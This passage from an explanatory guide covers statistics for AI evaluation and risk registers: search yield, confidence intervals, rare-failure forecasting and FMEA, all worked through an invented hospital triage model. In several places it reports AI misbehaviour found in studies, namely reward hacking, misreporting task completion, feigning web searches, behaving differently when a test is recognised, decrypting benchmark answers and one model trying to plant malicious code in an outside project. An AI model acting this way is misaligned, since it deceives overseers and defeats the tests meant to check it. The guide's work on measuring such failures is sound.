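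Slater and colleagues found less reward hacking in audits that used a codebase, even when they reused these scenarios. This held in three of four pairings of auditor and tested model, but the difference was not significant under the original yes-or-no grading. Reward hacking may have dropped because models behave better on realistic tasks or because the codebase restricts the auditor's choice of scenarios.

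More realistic test scenarios can lower a model's score for misbehaviour even when its behaviour hasn't improved. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic for *Petri 2.0* (2026), several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. The transcripts suggested that some models had overlooked the opportunities, which now came later and among more routine material.

### Why the search's error rate is not the failure rate in use

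The yield of an adaptive search is the share of its tests that fail. A high yield means the search is good at finding failures, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them, because the search is designed to return to inputs that cause failures.

Suppose 1% of the hospital's letters are faint scans with handwritten notes, and the model gets 70% of these wrong, compared with 5% of all other letters. An adaptive search finds this weakness and uses 80 of its 100 tests on such scans and 20 on other letters. It would find about 57 failures on average (80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.05), a yield of 57%. In the incoming post, the same model would fail on 5.65% of letters (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05), because only 1% of them are such scans.

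Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a framework from Google DeepMind, express the two goals mathematically:

S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

X = {x : f(x) ≥ λ}

Here f(x) is the severity of the model's error on input x, and p(x) is how common that input is. S is the average severity over the chosen mix of inputs, and X is the set of all inputs on which the severity reaches a threshold λ. Since p(x) affects S but not X, an input that reaches the threshold belongs to X however rarely it occurs.

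ProEval uses a different selection rule for each goal. To estimate an average, it picks the input that would most reduce its uncertainty about that average. To find failures, it picks inputs on which it predicts a severe error or is very unsure. Adaptive testing can estimate an average efficiently. ProEval came within one percentage point of the true value with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. But a search that simply follows failures, such as ProbeLLM's, doesn't correct for how common each input is, which is necessary for estimating an average.

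The scores from auditing agents have the same limitation. In Bloom, one model writes scenarios to provoke a behaviour in another, and each conversation continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. An elicitation rate of 30% would not mean that the tested model behaves this way in 30% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could provoke a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

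Comparing two models by yield is also risky, because an adaptive search tests each model on different inputs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends keeping complete logs of the order of tests for this reason. Petri adds another source of variation, because the auditor usually invents new scenario details in each run. According to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, this makes even repeated runs of the same scenario hard to compare. Testing both models on the same fixed set of discovered failures is fairer, although a set built from one model's failures will be biased against that model.

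The hospital should therefore record the 57 failures as examples of a weakness and leave the 57% out of any estimate of how often its model fails. It has to count how many faint scans with handwritten notes arrive, and test the model on a representative sample of them, to find the failure rate in use.

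## How much a test result shows about failures in use

The invented hospital draws 300 new scanned letters at random from its incoming post to estimate how often its model fails on such letters. Specialists check every letter, passes as well as failures, so the count doesn't need correcting for grading errors. The model gets 36 wrong, or 12%. It got 15% of the scanned letters wrong in the first test, and nobody has changed it since. The hospital has to decide which figure to use and estimate how far the true rate could be from it.

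### The margin of error

Another 300 letters from the same post would probably give a slightly different count. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. If a model has an error rate of *p* on a sample of *n* cases, the usual 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 36 errors in 300 letters, the margin is 3.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 8% to 16%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the hospital would need about 4,000 scanned letters to reduce it to one percentage point.

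The 15% error rate from the first test has an interval of about 11% to 19%. This overlaps widely with the new interval, so the lower figure is no evidence that the model has improved. The new result does confirm the weakness, because even the bottom of its interval is well above the 3.2% error rate on typed letters.

The formula assumes that letters fail independently, which is doubtful if one practice has a dirty scanner. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of letters from each practice and ρ is the correlation between errors in letters from the same practice. With ten letters from each of 30 practices and a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 7% to 17%.

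A grader that misses failures also widens the interval. Mohl and colleagues calculated that estimating a 10% flaw rate to within five percentage points takes 147 transcripts if the grader catches 95% of flaws, 177 if it catches 80% and 292 if it catches 50%. These figures assume the grader's detection rate is known, but measuring that rate is harder than measuring the flaw rate. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed flaws for a usable estimate of the detection rate, and if 10% of transcripts have a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 to find that many.

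### Ten false alarms from 200 slices

A slice discovery program can suggest hundreds of slices. Suppose the hospital checks 200 of them, and the model's true error rate is 5% on every one, the same as elsewhere. The hospital flags a slice if chance alone would produce a result at least that bad less than 5% of the time. It should expect about ten flags (200 × 0.05), all false.

These false alarms can look convincing. In a slice of 40 letters, the hospital would expect two errors, and five or more would occur by chance 4.8% of the time. A harmless slice with five errors is therefore flagged, and its 12.5% error rate is slightly higher than the rate for scanned letters in the fresh sample.

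The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With 200 slices, the hospital would flag a slice only if a result that bad had less than a 0.025% probability of arising by chance. The chance of one or more false alarms among the 200 is then at most 5%. But a slice of 40 letters would now need at least nine errors to be flagged. If the model's true error rate on such a slice were 15%, the hospital would miss the weakness about 86% of the time.

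The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags, instead of the chance of having any. The hospital sorts the 200 probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / 200) · q

It then flags the first *k* slices. If *q* is 10%, about one flag in ten may be false on average, which is acceptable if a flag only prompts someone to read more letters.

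Both corrections require a complete count of the comparisons, including slices that someone checked briefly and forgot. Retesting the flagged results on new data avoids the need for that count. If the first test produces 12 flags, ten false and two real, and the hospital retests those 12 on new letters at the 5% level, an average of 0.5 false flags will remain. The two real weaknesses will also be flagged again if the new samples are large enough. The drawback is that specialists must spend time labelling the new letters.

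The weakness on scanned letters passes all these checks. In the first test, the gap between scanned and typed letters was more than eight times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The Bonferroni correction for 200 slices requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors.

### Why the worst slice improves on retest

A measured error rate depends on both the true rate and chance. When an evaluator picks the slice with the highest measured rate, they tend to pick one where chance raised the rate, and its rate will usually be lower on new data. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% on each of 20 slices of 100 letters. The worst slice will have about nine errors on average, but the same slice will average five on a fresh 100 letters.

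Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can make useless repairs look effective. A hospital that bought new scanners after seeing the nine errors, and then counted five, would probably credit the scanners for the drop.

The size of the effect depends on the size of the slice and on how much the true rates differ. A standard way to allow for it moves each slice's rate towards the overall average:

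estimate = average + B · (measured rate − average)

B = V / (V + S)

*V* is the variance of the true error rates across slices, and *S* is the variance due to sampling within a slice. If true rates typically differ from the 5% average by about four points, the estimated error rate for the 300 scanned letters is about 13%, compared with the measured 15%. For the slice of 40 letters, the estimate is about 8%, compared with the measured 12.5%, because chance affects the measured rate more when there are so few letters.

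Some of the drop from 15% to 12% may be regression of this kind, since the hospital singled out scanned letters for looking bad. The fresh sample doesn't have this bias, so the hospital should use 12% as its estimate and as the baseline for judging any repair.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the model correctly labels all 100 test letters about sudden loss of vision. The interval formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean that the model never fails on such letters, and 100 letters can't show that. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a test with no failures very unlikely.

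If the failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For 100 letters it is 3%, so finding no failures in the test is compatible with three missed emergencies in every 100 such letters. A single failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

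*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same calculation to 100,000 chatbot conversations. A failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. Testing alone cannot establish a rate as low as the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, because the rule would require about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

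The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, each case reveals a failure with probability *rs*, and the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rs)

The table shows how many clean cases it takes to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more.

| Share of failures detected | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 59 |
| **80%** | 74 |
| **50%** | 119 |
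| **17%** | 351 |

Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to plan their audit of benchmarks. They set minimums of about 75 transcripts for human readers, assuming they would detect 80% of flaws, and about 120 for scanners, assuming 50%. They called these assumptions conservative, but their weakest scanner detected only 17% of the flaws that people confirmed. At that rate, even if the scanner flagged none of 120 transcripts, about 15% of them could still be flawed.

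The formula is also weak because it assumes that misses are independent. A scanner that can't detect a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time. For that kind, *s* is zero, and even a large number of clean transcripts is no evidence that the flaw is absent.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

An evaluator may also want to know how many surprises remain. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

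N₁ / n

where *n* is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a specialist sorts the 36 errors in the fresh sample by what went wrong. In 20 the software misread a symptom, in seven it missed a handwritten note, and in five it dropped the second page. Each of the other four is the only one of its kind, such as an upside-down scan. Dividing those four by the 36 errors gives an estimated 11% chance that the next error will be of a kind the hospital hasn't seen.

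The reasoning behind the formula is to remove each error in turn and check whether its kind still occurs among the other 35. It does for 32 of the errors but not for the other four, which are each the only one of their kind. If the hospital had seen any of those four last, it would have been a new kind of failure. This suggests that about 4 in 36 errors will be of a kind not yet seen. Since 12% of scanned letters produce an error, unseen kinds of failure should affect about 1.3% of scanned letters.

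The estimate depends on how finely the specialist sorts the errors. If each misread word counted as its own kind, nearly every error would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. The method also needs a random sample, so it doesn't work on the results of an adaptive search. The 11% estimates only how often new kinds of error will appear, and one of them could be far more dangerous than anything in the sample.

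### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from the test to use at that scale, even when the test shows no failures.

The method replaces the yes-or-no result for each request with the probability that the request produces the unwanted behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone sent the same request a thousand times. Even if each of 10,000 requests has only a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

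Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

with constants *C* and *k* that depend on the model and the behaviour. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extend the curve.

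For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 5%. Then −ln Q falls from 4.61 to 3.00, a factor of 0.65. The formula predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase, so the worst request in 10,000 should reach about 14%, and the worst in 100,000 about 28%. A developer could therefore learn from a test of 1,000 requests that users will probably send a request after release that succeeds on about one attempt in four.

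To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but it can be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand one. Across all settings, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of just the most extreme ones.

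For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they repeatedly sampled whole answers. Those forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The method has two main limits. First, a forecast from ten points is sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test, and the researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Second, they assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test, but real attackers have good reason to send different ones.

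### When the inputs change

All the calculations so far apply only to inputs like those in the test. At error rates of 12% for scanned letters and 3.2% for typed ones, doubling the share of scanned letters in the hospital's post from 15% to 30% will raise the overall error rate from about 4.5% to 5.8%, with no change in the model. The hospital can predict this rise because it knows the error rate for each format, but it has no such rate for a new referral form that wasn't in the test.

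OpenAI has measured how well a test on old inputs predicts failures after a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. A grader model counted the failures, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same grader to its real conversations.

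Most forecasts for three GPT-5 models were within a factor of two to five of the rate in use. Across these releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed substantially in 13 cases. The forecasting method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while testing with deliberately difficult prompts gave the right direction for seven, about as good as guessing. The method had a much smaller advantage over assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, because many rates had barely changed.

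The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. The main reason was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves real users, rather than a change in what users asked. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A test with the right inputs can therefore still give misleading results if the model runs in a different environment.

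Older inputs can still be useful for forecasting failures in ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts for recent models were within roughly a factor of three on average. But for six kinds of failure linked to agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. People did not use chatbots for much of this work when the WildChat conversations were collected.

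Neither test helps much with very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. The test transcripts often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

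A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested during the task. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use. The true figures may be higher, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

Evaluators mostly worry that results look too good when a model recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But a November 2026 study from the same company, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations.

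The gap may arise because models misidentify what the test is for. It was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. Because that is only a correlation, Hsu and Arnesen also changed the instructions. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

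An informal experiment from the same month seems to contradict this. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time in an artificial scenario, but 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. However, the added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one scenario.

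A model's capability score can also be inflated if the model recognizes the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web, in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A grader that checks only the final answer would wrongly record such runs as passes.

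A larger sample doesn't correct any of these distortions. With 10,000 runs of the scenario from the forum post, an evaluator could measure the 7% to within half a percentage point and still learn nothing about the 34%. This is one reason to be cautious when a test finds no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises reading such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

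Tests that use real inputs give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools have to return believable results. When the researchers had a language model invent those results for coding agents, a second model mistook the simulated run for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the first model had access to aids including the original run, the matching version of the code and records of past tool calls.

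## Writing a finding as a risk and rating it

The invented hospital now knows that its model gets about 12% of scanned letters wrong. A manager can't tell from that figure whether anyone will be harmed. To enter the finding in its risk register, the hospital has to describe how these errors could harm patients, and judge how severe that harm would be and how often it would occur.

### From a failure mode to a risk statement

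A risk statement links a cause, the event it leads to, the people affected, the consequence for them and the conditions of use. "The model is inaccurate on scans" gives only a hint of the cause. A full statement for the hospital would read:

*When the hospital books appointments from the model's labels without a second reading, misread text in a scanned letter can lead the model to label an urgent referral routine, so the patient joins the nine-month queue and may suffer lasting harm, such as loss of sight.*

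Each part of the statement allows a different remedy. Better scanning would address the cause, a nurse's second reading would change the conditions of use, and a shorter queue would reduce the consequence. The statement does not cover routine scanned letters that the model labels urgent. These need a separate entry because the same failure mode has a much milder consequence there, which is wasted appointments.

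In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk is a hazard whose severity and likelihood have been assessed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies these terms to AI and insists on stating the conditions of use. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city, and nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible task. Her template therefore has fields for the application, the users, the part of the system involved and any protected characteristic, such as race. One sample entry describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The trigger is its use on skin that isn't white, and the effect is a higher chance of missed cancers.

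### What an entry records

Besides the risk statement, a useful entry records the evidence and the version tested, the failure rate with its uncertainty interval, the severity, existing safeguards, confidence, an owner, a proposed mitigation and a status.

The version field should cover the surrounding software as well as the model, since a software mismatch was the main reason for OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The failure rate needs a denominator. If a fifth of all letters are scans, errors on 12% of scanned letters affect 2.4% of all letters, and a reader who sees only one of these figures may badly misjudge the size of the problem.

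Safeguards can greatly change a rating, and the people who test a model may not know about them. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), researchers asked practitioners in two organisations to comment on possible hazards. They recorded confirmations that a hazard could occur there separately from comments that qualified it because of an existing safeguard or formal procedure. The hospital could do the same by asking its booking staff what happens to a letter after the model labels it.

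A confidence interval reflects only sampling error. Evaluators may also be less confident in a finding because they are unsure what caused the failure, whether the answer key is correct, or whether the test resembles real use.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Many industries rate such entries with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers developed for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it in seven steps:

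1. A team lists the functions of a product, or the steps of a process.
2. It asks how each could go wrong. The answers are the failure modes.
3. It describes the effect of each failure mode and scores its severity from 1 to 10.
4. It identifies the cause and scores how often it occurs.
5. It lists the controls that could reveal the failure and scores detection.
6. It multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN).
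7. It plans remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

The RPN therefore runs from 1 to 1,000:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score has to mean that the failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected, which would give the highest scores to the failures that are easiest to detect.

The worksheet has one row for each failure mode. The invented hospital might write these two:

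| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model labels a letter about suspected heart failure routine** | Patient may die while waiting | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| **Model labels a routine letter urgent** | Another patient's appointment moves back a few days | 3 | 4 | 5 | 60 |

Two teams will score the same failure differently unless they agree on what each score means. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties scores to frequencies. Its occurrence scale runs from failures in under 0.01% of cases to failures in over 5%, and its detection scale runs from a chance of under 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance of over 20%. These ranges make scores comparable, but they suit processes that rarely fail. A model that errs on 6% of its inputs and one that errs on 60% would both get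 the top occurrence score.

### Why both rows score 60

The RPN ranks a possible death and a delayed appointment as equally urgent. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) criticises the common practice of picking whichever problem has the largest number. Multiplying the scores assumes that a severity of 10 is twice as bad as a severity of 5, but the scores are ranks, which establish only that it is worse. Quality Digest, a trade magazine for quality managers, calls this multiplication invalid for that reason.

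The result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the severity levels. The hospital could number its ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 without changing their order. The possible death would then score 3,072 (512 × 2 × 3) and the delayed appointment 80 (4 × 4 × 5).

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed", partly because the scale has gaps and very different failures can share a number. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible products. Twenty-four combinations of scores give 60, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

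Some users of FMEA reply that the RPN shouldn't decide the order. Richard Harpster wrote in a 2017 comment on Quality Digest that a class read from a table of severity against occurrence matters more. Khlaaf's index also separates the two, using a number for severity and a letter for frequency. Her skin cancer entry is rated 2B, meaning critical and probable. A fatal failure can never share a rating with a trivial one in such a scheme. The American and German car industries dropped the RPN from their joint FMEA handbook in 2019 and replaced it with a rating called action priority.

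Changing how the scores are combined helps less. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) suggests optionally weighting the scores, or adding the weighted scores instead of multiplying them. A plain sum would give the hospital's two failures different totals, 15 and 12. But another fatal failure, with scores of 10, 1 and 1, would also total 12 and tie with the delayed appointment.

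Ranking strictly by severity also has a drawback, because a remote chance of one death would always rank above a daily failure that leaves people disabled. With a table of severity against frequency, the hospital can openly decide the rating for each combination. It can also safely multiply real quantities, rather than ranks, such as the number of letters a month and the share that fail.

### Does the method suit machine learning?

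Khlaaf argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the wrong tool for AI. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at known rates. Software fails systematically, meaning that a flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and only a design change removes it. Engineers using FMEA also examine one component at a time, so they can miss failures caused by interactions between components that each work correctly.

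The hospital's results partly support this objection. Many of the model's errors on scans are systematic, and the 12% would change if practices bought better scanners, so it isn't a fixed property of the model in the way a failure rate can be for a valve. But the hospital can still measure how often such letters arrive and fail, which is enough to fill in an occurrence field as long as somebody updates it. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't know what users will send. Khlaaf's own framework doesn't solve that problem, since she leaves estimating likelihood to future work.

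Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies, who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, what they thought of FMEA. They liked its ordered steps, which gave structure to work that had often been free brainstorming. They could easily name failure modes but doubted they could name them all, and they found it hard to divide a large model into functions. They wanted the effect column to specify who is harmed, because harm to users and harm to the company can call for different priorities. They already found it difficult to score severity or likelihood in their own assessments, and one researcher described not knowing whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely.

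They also doubted that companies would make time for it, since product teams are rewarded for launching products. These were first impressions from interviewees who weren't safety engineers and had heard a explanation of about five minutes, with a car tyre as the example.

The result of an FMEA also depends on who does it. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied the method to the development of image generators, warns that an incorrect process map will make the analysis incomplete or inaccurate. The analysts' experience and their company's wish to launch quickly can also affect the analysis. The result is hard to check because most of the listed failures haven't happened yet.

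Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is an alternative that starts with the losses people want to avoid. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, then looks for actions that would be unsafe in some situation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an insulin controller and image generators, and found that its main steps could be used with some adaptation. At the invented hospital, the diagram might show that nobody tells the referral office when a patient in the routine queue gets worse. An FMEA of the model alone would miss this, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely a failure is, so the hospital has reason to use both.

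### Two audits built around FMEA

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, made FMEA part of an audit that a company does of its own product before launch. The auditors define the scope, map the people and the system, collect documents, run tests and reflect on the results. They start the FMEA during the mapping, before testing, and use its ranking to decide what to test. Afterwards they update the FMEA with the results and agree on a remediation plan with the engineers.

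The paper illustrates this with two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its failures mostly affect people who smile differently, including some autistic people. The other screens families for child abuse. A false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger, so the auditors might recommend cancelling the project.

Raji and colleagues estimate the likelihood of a failure from how often it occurred in adversarial tests, in which auditors deliberately try to make the system fail. This step needs correcting, because how often a deliberate search finds failures is weak evidence of how often they occur in use. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and warn against audits that serve only to protect its reputation.

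*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the procedure for hospitals, which usually can't change a model but can change how they use it. It counts a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because this indicates a high risk of future errors.

One worked example is an audit of a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The model's overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditor noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints appeared unusually often among the errors. The auditor then labelled all such hips in the data, including those the model had got right, and found an error rate of 50% among them. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) adds that the model's sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected, had dropped at the cutoff its developers chose in advance.

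The audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death. Occurrence ranged from at most once in six months (1) to several times a day (4). The audit did not score detection, because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, so nearly every row would have had the same score. Liu and colleagues use the resulting number only to rank risks and as a baseline for later audits. They reject any threshold for acceptable risk and say that the number doesn't measure safety.

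For patients with abnormal hips, the audit recommended further monitoring and, if the failure mode was confirmed, possibly excluding them from the model's intended use. Exclusion works only if staff can recognise these patients before the model processes the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusion can create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. Other options are having a person check every output, changing the cutoff, retraining the model on more of the difficult cases, or withdrawing it.

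### Who chooses the scores

People tend to score risks too low. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, attribute this partly to optimism and partly to incentives, since a high rating can delay a launch or require spending on controls. Later estimates also tend to move towards the first one mentioned. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing direct estimates of likelihood and impact with 64 factors that an assessor can document. To judge how likely a biased decision is, for example, the assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for bias, how varied the affected population is and how many incidents there have been.

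Such questions make it harder to hide a guess, but someone still has to decide how much each answer counts. The scheme also adds scores, much as FMEA multiplies them. A measured failure rate is better evidence where one exists. Severity is usually not measured, so the hospital should ask several clinicians to rate it separately before they discuss it.

### The hospital's entry

A count of the incoming post shows 10,000 letters a month, a fifth of them scanned, compared with 15% in the original test. The estimate of patients affected is then a product of real quantities:

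10,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × ⅓ = 80

The first three figures give 240 errors a month. The last is an assumption that a third of these errors are urgent letters marked routine. The hospital example, including the complete entry, is invented.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | Urgent scanned referral labelled routine, so the patient waits too long | Full statement above |
| **Evidence and version** | 300 scanned letters from the incoming post; model and text-extraction software unchanged since the first test | Specialists checked every letter |
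| **Failure rate** | 12% of scanned letters (8% to 16%) | Measured |
| **Scale** | 2,000 scanned letters and about 240 errors a month | Measured volume, calculated errors |
| **Patients affected** | About 80 a month | Assumes that a third of errors are missed urgent letters |
| **Cause** | Mainly misread text | Retyping test; page layout not ruled out |
| **Severity** | Catastrophic at worst; for most patients, a longer wait | Clinicians' judgement |
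| **Existing safeguards** | No second reading; family doctors can telephone | Staff interviews; assumes that calls catch nothing |
| **Rating** | Severity 1, frequency A (frequent) | Judgement |
| **Confidence** | High that scans do worse, low in the figure of 80 | Judgement |
| **Proposed mitigation** | A nurse reads every scanned letter labelled routine | Effect not yet tested |
| **Owner** | Head of outpatient services | Appointed |
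| **Status** | Open, awaiting a decision on the nurse's time | Current |

The assumption that a third of the errors are missed urgent letters matters as much as the measured 12% error rate. If only a tenth were, 24 patients a month would be affected. The hospital can replace the assumption with a count, because specialists have already checked the 36 errors in the sample and only need to identify which were missed urgent letters. If 12 of them were, the estimate would still be 80 patients a month, but with an interval of about 36 to 124, since it would be based on 12 cases in a sample of 300.

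The frequency rating also depends on whether the scale counts failures over time or per case. Eighty letters a month is two or three a day, which would get the top score in the hip-fracture audit. It is also 0.8% of all letters, which would get a middling score on a per-case scale. A small clinic using the same model might see one such letter a month and rate the risk lower, although each patient who sends a scanned letter would be in just as much danger.

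"Catastrophic" describes the severity of the worst outcome and "frequent" describes how often the mislabelling happens, so together they don't mean that patients die every day. Most patients who wait too long will come to no lasting harm. If one in 100 were lastingly harmed, that would be about ten people a year. The hospital has no data on this share, so it should write "unknown" in the entry and look for evidence in its records of past delays.

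The retyping test helps in choosing the mitigation. It attributed 69% of the failures to the scans, so if missed urgent letters follow the same pattern, perfect scanning would still leave about 25 patients a month waiting too long. A nurse could catch both kinds of error, but would have to read up to 2,000 letters a month, or nearly 100 every working day.

### Inconsistencies, single failures and suspicions

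An inconsistency needs a different kind of rate. Suppose the hospital runs the same 500 letters twice and 15 of them change label. The entry should record that 3% of letters changed label between two identical runs, and shouldn't call this an error rate. If there are only two labels and none of the 15 letters is borderline, one label in each conflicting pair must be wrong. That makes at least 15 errors in 1,000 outputs, so the model's average error rate over the two runs is at least 1.5%, whatever the answer key contains. The consequence also differs, because two patients with the same condition may get different treatment by chance.

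For open-ended answers, evaluators can compare how often each kind of answer appears before and after a change in the prompt. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes treating a material change in this distribution as a possible sign of risk, especially in uses covered by rules on discrimination. A change alone doesn't show that anyone would be harmed, so evaluators should investigate it before giving it a rating. The entry should include both prompts and the settings so someone else can repeat the comparison.

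A failure seen once should go into the register if its consequence could be serious. The run in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside project would have deserved an entry even if nothing like it had happened again. Among the hospital's 300 letters, one upside-down scan caused an error. One failure in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, or some 30 letters a month. The entry should give that upper limit, keep the original letter and output, and state how many reruns reproduced the error. If none did, the status becomes "not reproduced" rather than "resolved". Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors even when a safeguard prevented harm, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

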